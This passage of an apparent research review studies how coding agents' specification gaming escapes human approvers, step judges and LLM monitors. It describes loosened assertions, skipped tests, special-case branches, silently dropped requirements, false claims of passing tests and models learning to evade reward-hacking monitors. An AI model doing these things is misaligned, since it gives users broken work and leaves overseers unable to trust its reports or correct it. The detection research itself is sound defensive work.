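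Some of the closest experiments test whether people read what they approve, and others test whether people or models recognise a bad step when they read it. None used weakened tests, scattered special cases or shrinking scope, so their results apply to these patterns only by inference.

### Whether people read the prompts

Claude Code can ask the user for permission before each action. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too.

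A more informative experiment used 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may stop reading prompts as they see more of them, but the drop could also occur because testers who never read prompts get through more of them.

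Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a special environment where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project.

A dangerous command looks alarming to anyone who reads it, while a test weakened by a wider rounding tolerance does not, especially if a sensible comment accompanies the change. If most testers let the dangerous command through, few reviewers in the same frame of mind would reject the wider tolerance.

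Users review plans more closely and reject 39% of them. A user who reads the plan can catch scope reduction by noticing a missing requirement before the agent builds anything. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often rejected plans left out a requirement.

For many users, nobody reviews the steps. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Since August 2026, the classifier has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. It is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The six edits that mattered in the invoicing run were reversible changes to files in the user's own project, so the classifier would probably have allowed them all.

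In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files, changing deployment settings and running destructive commands. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. This share was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%).

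Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line records of changes, were more careful with four of the seven types. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A loosened assertion normally appears in a diff, so it may get more attention than a shell command. But an agent can comment out an assertion with a one-line shell command, as in the earlier `sed` example. The answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar action without close review can be reasonable.

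### When the problem lies in earlier steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in structure to gradual gaming. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step and the user's restriction.

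Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each participant used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
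| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More context helped, but participants who had every relevant fact on the screen still approved between a quarter and a third of the violating requests. The first two interfaces left out both the history and the user's restriction, so the experiment can't show how much the history alone helped. Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking the steps reduced approvals of violating requests by 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

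A third of the violating requests were recognisable from the action alone, for example because the action sent something to a prohibited recipient. With the full log, participants approved 10 of these 40 requests (25%) and 29 of the 80 whose violation depended on earlier steps (36%). The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are small. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either the full log or the linked view.

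These participants had two advantages over someone reviewing a coding agent. The user had stated a rule that the request broke, whereas nobody in the invoicing run had forbidden the agent to widen a tolerance. Participants also had a reason to stay suspicious, because half of the requests were violations. Bad steps are much rarer in ordinary use, so approval rates there could well be higher.

### Judging a single assertion

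Reviewing a test edit means judging an assertion, and programmers are not very good at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by a language model, and asked them whether each assertion correctly described what the function does. The programmers gave the right answer for 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

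Plain-language explanations did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but the programmers were significantly more confident with the incomplete comment. An agent's stated reason for an edit might likewise reassure a reviewer without helping them judge the edit.

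The incorrect assertions in this study had the opposite fault from a weakened test, because they rejected some right answers. A weakened test accepts wrong ones. In this invented example, an agent loosens a test of a function that finds overdue invoices:

```diff
- assert find_overdue(invoices) == [inv_3, inv_7]
+ assert all(inv.is_overdue for inv in find_overdue(invoices))
```

The agent could say that the order of the results doesn't matter. The new assertion is true of any correct program, so a reviewer who checks only whether it is correct should approve it. But it also passes if the function misses every overdue invoice and returns an empty list.

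The more relevant result is therefore how well programmers judged completeness, or how fully an assertion captures what the function does. Kaufman and Murali compared these ratings with how many planted bugs each correct assertion could catch. The correlation was 0.18, so the ratings were better than chance but only weakly related to the assertion's real strength. But the programmers saw one assertion at a time. A reviewer who sees the old line above the new one has a better chance of noticing that the test has become looser, though they may still accept the reason for the change.

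Reviewers of real projects do accept weak tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that agents wrote to make code faster. Most came with tests that also pass on the old, slow code. This is normal for tests that check whether the results have stayed the same, but such tests can't show that the code got faster. Nine of the 30 fixes brought no significant improvement or made the code slower on the main workload. The reviewers judged finished changes, so the study doesn't show whether they would have approved each step.

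Milanese and colleagues found that human developers remove tests more often than agents do, so reviewers are also used to seeing deleted tests. A reviewer who has approved many deletions by coworkers has little reason to question one by an agent.

### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who had the time and tools to examine an agent's work properly. In six short Python tasks, 36 participants asked a coding agent to write a function, which it put directly into their file. They then had to get the function to pass a set of hidden checks before handing it off. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the checks caught in two others, and had a silent defect, which the checks missed, in the remaining two.

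The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. In one task, the function was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

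Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The other 43 cases failed at different points:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
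| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Most participants checked the work, but often in a way that could not have exposed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, they did not check more often, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Either the feedback or the practice could explain the improvement, because every participant had both.

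A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a reviewer who catches a bad edit at step 14 of a long run may have relaxed again well before the next one at step 22.

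The defects resemble special cases and narrowed requirements, because the code works on the checked inputs and fails on others. Participants judged a complete function against written requirements, and spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Someone approving a single edit in under a minute has less information and would probably miss more. But the fix rate depends heavily on the defect, and ranged from 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task to 8% in the hardest.

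### Models that check every step

A language model doesn't get tired of prompts, so it might review steps better than a person. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with simulated customer-support runs, in which an agent looks up an order, checks whether the customer is eligible and issues a refund. Mohammadi used a script to produce correct runs and inserted one fault into each of 300 copies, so that every faulty run could be compared with a clean original.

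The comparison matters because a judge that flags runs at random will also flag some faulty ones. Mohammadi corrects for this with a measure called paired discrimination:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

A perfect judge scores 1, while a judge that flags everything scores 0.

Four of the six types of fault, including a refund without the eligibility check and a refund of the wrong amount, left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that was given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so it also flagged most of the faults inserted into refunds of that kind.

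The same model did far better when it had the whole run and instructions to check each step. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 1. When it had every step but instructions to judge only the reply, its score fell to 0.69, so a reviewer's instructions matter as well as the information it has. The model was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, which is small and old by current standards.

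The same subtraction allows a rough comparison with the human reviewers, although their tasks were different and probably harder. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study rejected 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones, a difference of 0.23. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the difference was 0.37 with the short description and 0.62 with the linked steps.

Mohammadi's result is good evidence that checking steps works, but only for faults within a single step. The judge also had a written procedure specifying what should happen and in what order. A reviewer has no such procedure for deciding which of a coding agent's test edits are justified.

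The judge missed most false statements in the agent's replies. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to each of 50 correct replies, and the judge flagged only nine of them. It passed one run in which the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, although no step had done so. A false claim in a coding agent's closing report might get past a step reviewer in the same way.

The judge was also much less reliable with faults that arose naturally. Mohammadi had the same model carry out 60 support runs itself, and automatic rules found that it had stopped too early in 13 of them. The step judge flagged six of those 13. In the seven it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had dealt with the request. The fault was an omission, so there was no wrong step for the judge to find. Seven runs is a small sample, but it is the closest thing to a direct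 test of a step judge on scope reduction.

### An agent that approves its own steps

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had agents build statistical models to score as well as possible on a public test set. The instructions were to try a change, keep it if the score improved, and repeat. In one task, the right answers were random coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% on new data. An agent's public score will still rise if it keeps every lucky improvement. Each decision to keep a change follows the instructions, but together these decisions produce a model that fits only the public answers.

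Two model judges agreed that agents had gamed this task in 41 runs. In all 41, the evidence came from the course of the run and was not directly visible in the submitted code. The steps the judges cited typically stretched over about half of the run, compared with about a third in gamed runs across all the tasks. Some of these agents may also have taken a plainly forbidden step, such as reading the answers directly, so the 41 runs may not all be cases of acceptable steps adding up.

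In a further experiment across all three tasks, the agents had to label each change as valid, invalid or unsure, give a short reason, and discard any change they marked invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded change, 56.3% gamed the task with this rule and 55.6% without it. In the runs that still gamed the task, the agent must have either failed to mark the offending change invalid or kept it anyway. The agents were judging their own work, so an independent step reviewer might do better.

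### A ranking of the patterns

The ranking in the table below assumes a reviewer who reads each step and the agent's reason for it, but doesn't compare the work with the baseline. A reviewer who just clicks through the prompts will approve all of these patterns. The ranking depends mainly on whether the step itself contains anything to object to. A reviewer can see that a test was deleted, but there is no step to review when the agent silently ignores a requirement.

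The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported something similar. About half (51%) had intervened because an agent changed more than they had asked for, which they could see as it happened. Missing work tends to become visible only at the end, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

Every position in the table is an inference, because no study has compared the patterns directly. The order of neighbouring rows is especially uncertain.

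| Rank (1 = most likely to be approved) | Pattern | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaving out a requirement without saying so | No step contains the omission, so there is nothing to reject | Inference with limited support: Mohammadi's step judge passed 7 of 13 runs that stopped too early |
| 2 | Building features that work only separately | The code for each feature is sound and passes its test | Inference only |
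| 3 | Replacing many snapshots at once | One wrong line is hard to find among hundreds of expected changes | Inference with weak support: 55% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large changes difficult to review |
| 4 | Adding a special case or error handling that looks general | It looks like ordinary care and fails only on untested inputs | Inference with moderate support: Dissanayake and colleagues' participants left 61% of silent defects unfixed, despite having more time and information than a step reviewer |
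| 5 | Loosening an assertion or a tolerance | The new test is still true of a correct program, and there is usually a plausible reason | Inference with weak support: the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study judged the completeness of assertions poorly, but did not see the old version |
| 6 | Skipping or deleting a test | The loss is obvious, but tests are often flaky or out of date | Inference only |
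| 7 | Narrowing a requirement in a plan that the user must approve | The user is reading about what the agent will build | Inference with weak support: Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, for unknown reasons |
| 8 | Adding a branch for the exact values in a test | The values are hard to justify, especially if the reviewer has the test open | Inference with weak support: the model judge used by Gabor and colleagues caught nearly all the known cases, but it read short finished programs |

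## Which measurements of the whole run reveal the pattern?

A reviewer who approved every step can still measure the whole run after it ends. A trajectory-level signal is a quantity calculated from the complete run, or from its start and end states, that isn't visible in any single step. Some signals take seconds to compute and others take hours of an engineer's time, but all of them sometimes flag honest work.

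### The net difference from the baseline

The simplest signal compares the finished repository with the baseline and ignores everything in between. In the run where the agent raised a performance limit eight times, the eight edits collapse into one:

```diff
- MAX_MS = 200
+ MAX_MS = 426
```

Comparing the state at the start of the run with the state at the end exposes gradual drift and weakened tests. It also avoids flagging an agent that loosened a test while debugging and later restored it. The comparison should include the settings that control testing, because an agent can weaken a suite without editing any test. *The Verification Horizon* lists several such changes, to time limits, retries and the selection of tests to run. The net difference can't show a requirement that the agent never started on.

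The difference is quick to compute but can take a long time to read. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. The agents edited a test file in 81.5% of their patches for these tasks, so a changed test file is not suspicious by itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) uses a narrower screen for removed assertions, new skip markers, and code that passes the agent's tests but fails the original ones.

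Goel and colleagues also replayed the agent's edits in order to trace each block of the final patch to the step that last changed it. A reviewer can then find the reason the agent gave when it made the change. The replay matched the final code exactly in 96.7% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, a third of the patches contained at least one block that the method couldn't trace.

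They then removed each block in turn and reran the tests to see whether the code needed it. By this measure, 33% of the blocks in the developers' own code were unneeded, so an unneeded block isn't necessarily suspicious. A special case written for a test would look needed, because removing it makes that test fail.

### The original tests on the final code

A reviewer can find out whether edited tests are hiding a failure by putting the original test files back and running them on the finished program. This takes one run of the suite and exposes skipped tests, loosened assertions and rewritten answers if the program currently gets something wrong. It does not expose special cases, because the agent wrote them to fit the original tests. Ghosh ran such checks on a copy of the agent's files taken after its environment had shut down, so the agent could not interfere.

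It also shows that some alarming edits aren't specification gaming. In six runs by Gabor and colleagues, Google's Gemini deleted the test script but produced a correct solution each time. The deletions were probably cleanup.

Original tests can fail for good reason when the user has asked for different behaviour. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a 12-line code change to jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, that required updates to five tests in three files. The reviewer has to check whether each failure results from the requested change.

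The original test may also be wrong. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for such errors before an agent starts work. A language model translates the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and translates the tests separately. The proof checker Lean then verifies any contradiction between the two. On SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the highest detection rate for any model was 72.8% of the conflicts, and the highest proof rate was 51.1%. The system found nine of 22 conflicts from real projects. Such a proof would support an agent's claim that a test was wrong, but only if both translations were faithful.

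### Mutation score

If a test suite becomes weaker while the program stays correct, the original tests will all still pass. The loss shows up as a drop in mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that the suite catches.

Each faulty copy of the program is called a mutant, and a suite kills a mutant if a test that passed on the intact program now fails. This mutant rounds amounts down instead of to the nearest cent:

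```diff
- return amount.quantize(CENT, ROUND_HALF_UP)
+ return amount.quantize(CENT, ROUND_DOWN)
```

To measure test weakening, the reviewer runs the old and new test suites on the same mutants, which are copies of the code with deliberate bugs, and compares the share each suite detects. For example, if a mutant makes some totals a cent too low, a test with a tolerance of 0.005 detects it, but one with a tolerance of 0.05 still passes.

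The method also exposes new tests that check very little. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), one mutant replaced the body of a mail-handling function with a line that returned 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test for a case where 0 was the right answer, so the test still passed.

Mutation testing is slow because each mutant needs its own test run. With 200 mutants, two suites of 80 tests and a tenth of a second per test, it takes up to 53 minutes, compared with 8 seconds to rerun the original suite once. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 5–20%. Such mutants lower both scores but don't affect the number of kills lost between the old suite and the new one.

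Standard tools make simple changes to code that even a weak test suite often catches. Kiele and colleagues instead showed a language model the existing tests and asked for a bug that would pass them. On two sets of short Python problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the results passed those tests but failed a much larger suite, compared with 4.4% and 5.7% for a standard tool. An auditor could adapt this method by asking a model for bugs that pass the agent's suite and counting how many the original suite catches.

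Deleting the tests for a feature the user wanted removed also lowers the score, unless the reviewer plants faults only in code that is meant to stay. More seriously, the score doesn't depend on whether the tests' expected answers are right. If an agent changes an expected shipping cost from 14.00 to 16.50 because the program returns 16.50, the new test catches about as many planted faults as the old one, so the reviewer can see the problem only by looking at the original test.

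Agents usually seem to strengthen test suites when they edit them. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed in 271 tasks. The existing tests in the files the agents edited caught 45.6% of the faults, the tests the agents added or changed caught 68.1%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. The existing tests were at a disadvantage because they predated the code. The sample also includes only successful runs.

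### Does mutation score track real strength?

Planted faults are useful only if a suite that catches them also catches real bugs. Earlier research on mostly human-written tests found that this link largely disappeared when researchers compared suites of equal size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. They counted a bug as detected if at least one test in the suite passed on the repaired method and failed on the faulty one.

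Models whose test suites had higher mutation scores also detected more real bugs. The correlation was 0.86 across 13 model configurations, and between 0.70 and 0.83 when every suite had the same number of tests. The correlation was weak among suites by a single model. The score therefore seems useful for ranking models but much less useful for ranking one model's suites.

These results come from tests that the models wrote after seeing correct code. Mutation testing doesn't apply when the code already contains the bug, because it starts from passing tests and so leaves out any test that exposes the bug.

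If the agent only removed or loosened checks, the new version of the test suite can't kill a mutant that the old one missed, so any drop in the mutation score is a real loss of strength. The lost mutants may not resemble bugs that someone would introduce, though. A higher score after an agent has rewritten the suite is weaker evidence that the suite has improved, because the new tests may record wrong behaviour as correct.

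### Changed inputs

Changing the values in a test while keeping the rule exposes special cases, as it did with the Thanksgiving branch. This is easy if someone can work out the new answers without using the program. Sometimes the rule lets you check the program's output without knowing the exact answer. For example, refunding an invoice in two parts should return the same total as refunding it at once.

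Searching the code for values from the tests is easier to automate than running the program on changed inputs, but it misses more. Ghosh's search rule caught 20 of 44 special cases and raised no false alarms on 202 honest runs. It missed branches for trivial values, such as returning 0 when the input is 0, and general-looking rules adjusted to fit the test. Changed inputs should catch more of these because they test what the program does.

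A program that does not game the specification may fail if a different rule applies to the new value. For example, if a refund of 40 euros works, one of 41 should too, unless the customer paid only 40.

### Held-out tests that combine features

SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, compares pass rates on visible and held-out tests. The difference reveals features that work separately but not together. For the invoicing library, a held-out test could refund part of a two-year-old invoice in yen, which requires refunds, historic rates and yen rounding to work together.

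These tests take a lot of work because someone has to write them from the specification, confirm that a correct program can pass them, and keep them away from the agent. Once the agent has seen the results and can try again, the tests are no longer fully held out. An honest agent can also fail them through lack of skill, or because a test requires something that isn't in the specification. The related ablation described earlier shows whether the finished product uses a library's code at all.

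### The requirement ledger

A requirement ledger lists everything the user asked for and records, for each item, the code that implements it, the evidence that it works and its status. It is the best signal of scope reduction because it starts from what should exist. The list must come from the original request, not from the agent's plan.

A model can do some of the careful reading needed to fill in the ledger. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) uses one prompt to link requirements to code and another to look for false links. It accepts code that "implements or references" a requirement, which is too loose for an audit because a comment saying that historic rates will be added later would count, so the evidence should be the result of a check.

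Someone other than the agent should judge the entries, because self-review achieved little in Wang and Zhang's tests. Some gaps are innocent, for example when the existing code already met a requirement or the user dropped it during the run.

### The order of events

A reviewer can search a log of test runs and edits for cases where a test fails, the agent edits that test, and the test then passes with no change to the program in between. In these cases, the edit made the test pass, not a repair to the program. The search is easy if each test is named in the log, but many logs contain only a total. The same sequence appears when an agent corrects a faulty test or fixes a typo in a test it has just written. The search should cover only tests that existed at the baseline, which excludes the second case.

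A common threshold is hard to set because agents differ greatly in how they use tests. Goel and colleagues looked for the honest sequence, in which a test fails, the agent repairs the program and the test then passes. Among patches with edited tests, they found this sequence in the logs for 38.2% of GPT-6 Astra's patches and none of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. The average was 8.7%.

The order of events is little help with special cases. Ghosh found that the number of failed test runs before a special case was no better than chance at separating cheating runs from others. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case before running any test, apparently because it had read the test file.

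### The closing report and the record

The last signal is whether each separate claim in the closing report has an event that supports it. This reveals overselling, including work that the agent describes as finished but never did.

Simple checks against the log can expose false or unsupported claims in an agent's report. If the agent reports that the tests pass, the reviewer can find the last test run and confirm that no file changed afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found reports of passing tests in runs where the log recorded failed build checks. An agent may also dismiss a failure as predating its own work. *FeatureArc* (2026) counts this claim as supported only if a test at the baseline confirms it.

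This comparison finds false statements more easily than omissions. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 52 runs and never mentioned the special case unprompted, mostly because they wrote no visible text. When asked for a final report, they disclosed it every time. Asking the agent to report what it changed and why is therefore an easy improvement, at least with these models.

A reviewer also has to read the agent's report before calling a run dishonest. In a pilot with a small model, labeling runs by actions alone marked nine as false claims of success, although all nine reports had disclosed the test edit.

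### Auditing the invoicing run

The invoicing run ended with 79 passing tests and a report that the library supported multiple currencies. The table shows what three of the checks find for the six edits that mattered:

| Step | Edit | Original tests on the final code | Changed inputs | Requirement ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Wider rounding tolerance | Three fail | Not tried | Totals correct to the cent: met |
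| 22 | Skipped exchange-rate test | The skipped test fails | Not applicable | No separate entry |
| 31 | Branch for yen | Pass | Correct for other yen amounts | Met |
| 38 | Branch for the tested refunds | Pass | Other refund amounts fail | Met only for the test's amounts |
| 47 | Fixed exchange-rate table | The skipped test fails | Not tried | Replaced by a fixed table |
| 55 | Historic rates postponed | No test covers them | Nothing to run | Postponed |

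Four of the user's 80 original tests fail on the final code. The skipped test was flaky, so the auditor runs it ten times. It fails every time because the library no longer calls the rate service. The agent's statement that the tests pass is true only of the suite it edited.

To measure the mutation score, the auditor plants 200 faults in the baseline version of the rounding code, which passes all of its original tests. The old test suite detects 168 of the faults (84%), and the new one detects 143 (71.5%). If no test could detect 20 of the 32 faults that the old suite missed, excluding those 20 would raise the scores to 93% and 79%, but the new suite would still detect 25 fewer faults than the old one. This drop matters even if the agent now corrects the totals, because the wider tolerance would let later rounding errors through.

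The ledger lists 9 of the 12 requirements as met, one as met only for the test's amounts, one as replaced by a fixed table and one as postponed. One of the 9, correct totals, is listed as met because it passed tests with the wider tolerance. It fails the original tests, so only 8 requirements are met.

No single check finds all five harmful edits. The original tests expose the edits at steps 14, 22 and 47, the changed amounts expose the refund branch, and only the ledger exposes the missing historic rates. The suspicious order of events appears only at step 14. At step 22, the test had already passed again before the agent skipped it.

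The yen branch passes every check. It works for every yen amount the auditor tries, and removing it would make the library worse. A rule against adding branches would have rejected it along with the refund branch.

### Training against the signals

Developers can turn a useful signal into a training reward. In the training described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model judged submissions that had passed the tests, and those it classed as successful hacks earned no reward. An agent trained this way may learn to satisfy the check instead of the specification. *hacktrace* (2026) notes that training against a monitor changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a small model learned to evade its monitors, and a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it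 worked during training.

Those findings concern learned monitors. For the signals in this catalogue, the likely results are an inference from what each one leaves out:

| Signal used as a reward | How an agent could score well without meeting the specification |
|---|---|
| Small net difference in the tests | Leave the tests alone and write special cases |
| Original tests | Fit the program to those tests |
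| Mutation score | Write tests that record everything the program does, right or wrong |
| Changed inputs | Handle the usual changes instead of the general rule |
| Held-out tests | Learn what they contain from the rewards for repeated attempts |
| Requirement ledger | Produce code and evidence that look right for each entry |
| Order of events | Edit a test before running it for the first time |
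| Closing report | Make fewer claims that anyone can check |

Some evidence from outside training supports the first of these shifts, since agents in ImpossibleBench still cheated in other ways when the test files were read-only. Using several signals together would make evasion harder, since a special case that passes the original tests may still fail on changed inputs. Developers would also need to keep at least one good signal out of training, because reward can rise whether the agent is doing better work or evading the checks.

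## How well do reviewers who read the whole run detect gaming?

A reviewer can also read the record of a run and judge whether the agent gamed the task. Because the records are long, this reviewer is usually a language model acting as a monitor. Published scores for monitors range from very good to worse than chance, largely because the studies used different kinds of gaming and gave the monitors different evidence. None of the studies was designed to measure gaming that builds up from individually acceptable steps.

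### Naming the hacking commands

HackBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests whether a monitor can name the exact commands that carried out a hack. It contains 169 runs in which agents did machine-learning research, such as training a small language model on a fixed budget. The median record is over a million characters long. The runs have a median of 264 commands and a median of one hacking command.

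In 128 of the runs, the hack is synthetic. A model inserted the hacking commands into a real run and edited the later output to match. Two other models checked the result, and people settled any disagreements between them. The other 41 runs contain hacks that agents committed unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the records for candidates, so hacks it tends to miss are probably underrepresented.

Each monitor returns a list of command numbers. Precision is the share of the listed commands that are hacks, and recall is the share of the hacks that are on the list. F1 combines the two:

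F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a run has one hacking command, and the monitor lists it along with one innocent command. Precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. If the monitor lists only the innocent command, all three are zero. Li and colleagues calculated the scores for each run and then averaged them:

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (best of eight) | 64.9% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
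| Muse Wonder | 61.5% | 67.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| GLM-5.2 (worst of eight) | 32.3% | 37.4% | 33.0% |

The best monitor missed about 27% of the hacking commands in an average run. Every run in the benchmark contains a hack, so the results don't show how often these monitors would flag a run that has none.

Some of the hacks are hard to recognise without knowing the research field. In one task, an agent has to teach an image classifier new classes without letting it forget the old ones. An agent can score about as well as a published method by freezing a pretrained model and teaching it almost nothing, because freezing the model prevents forgetting. The commands it runs to do this look like ordinary research.

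### Runs with many hacking commands

Since the median is one, at least 85 of the 169 runs contain exactly one hacking command. The rest average at least 14.6 each, and one run contains 383. These are the runs most likely to resemble gradual gaming, but Li and colleagues don't report results by number of hacking commands.

The scoring would make such runs look difficult even if they weren't. A monitor that lists one of 15 hacking commands and nothing else has a recall of 7% and an F1 of 12.5%, although that one command would be enough for a user who only wanted to know whether to trust the run.

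A run can also contain many hacking commands without being gradual. An agent that fabricates 50 result files may issue 50 commands, any one of which would reveal the gaming. In the invoicing run, it isn't clear which commands a labeller should mark. Skipping the exchange-rate test at step 22 caused harm only because the agent removed the rate lookup at step 47.

HackBench therefore offers little direct evidence about gradual gaming. It does show that monitors miss many hacks that are explicit enough for someone to label, and they would probably miss a larger share of the edits in the invoicing run.

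### With and without the agent's reasoning

Monitors detect gaming much better when the agent's written reasoning reveals it. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 runs in which an agent passed a task's checks without solving it as intended, and 2,352 legitimate runs. GPT-5.4 gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It scored every exploit in three versions, two of which hid some or all of the agent's reasoning.

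In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate run, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how many exploits the monitor catches if the user accepts false alarms on 5% of legitimate runs.

| What the monitor saw of each exploit | AUC | Exploits caught |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
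| Commands and their output only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC falls only slightly, but the share of exploits caught drops by almost half. That share matters more in practice because gaming is rare. At the rate assumed earlier, 20 gaming runs in 1,000, the monitor flags 49 honest runs either way. With the full record, it also flags about 16 gaming runs, so a quarter of its alarms are correct. With only commands and output, it flags about nine gaming runs, so 15% are correct.

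Rewriting the reasoning reduced detection most for exploits that resemble legitimate work. AUC fell by 0.04 for very simple methods that happened to pass and by 0.03 for solutions that met the task's literal requirements but not its intent, compared with 0.02 overall. These exploits are also the closest to gradual gaming.

The result for the full record probably overstates how well reviewers would detect gradual gaming. A prompt had told the agents to look for ways around the checks, so many presumably discussed their exploits openly. An agent that considers its choice "likely acceptable", like the one in the cattrs task, does not describe it as an exploit. The version with rewritten reasoning is a better guide, but Bercovich and colleagues seem to have rewritten only the runs with exploits, since the legitimate runs have the same average score in all three comparisons. The editing itself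 may therefore have made the exploits look more or less suspicious.

### Judging runs alone or in groups

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether monitors do better when they can compare runs. Its dataset, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent that average about 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them. In 249 of them, the agent is honest but its behavior looks enough like a hack that a reviewer has to think about it.

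The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. The score is a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for spotting gaming runs and honest runs. Random guessing on an even mix of the two would score about 50%, so judging runs one at a time was no better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest run but missed most of the gaming ones, and its score rose by 34 percentage points when it saw ten runs at a time.

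Honest runs seem to help by showing the monitor what normal work looks like. Monitors got better at naming the type of gaming as the share of honest runs in the group of runs rose from 25% to 90%. But if most agents take the same shortcut, it starts to look normal. Groups are easy to get in training, where common methods generate several attempts at each task, but a user who runs an agent once has no other runs to compare it with.

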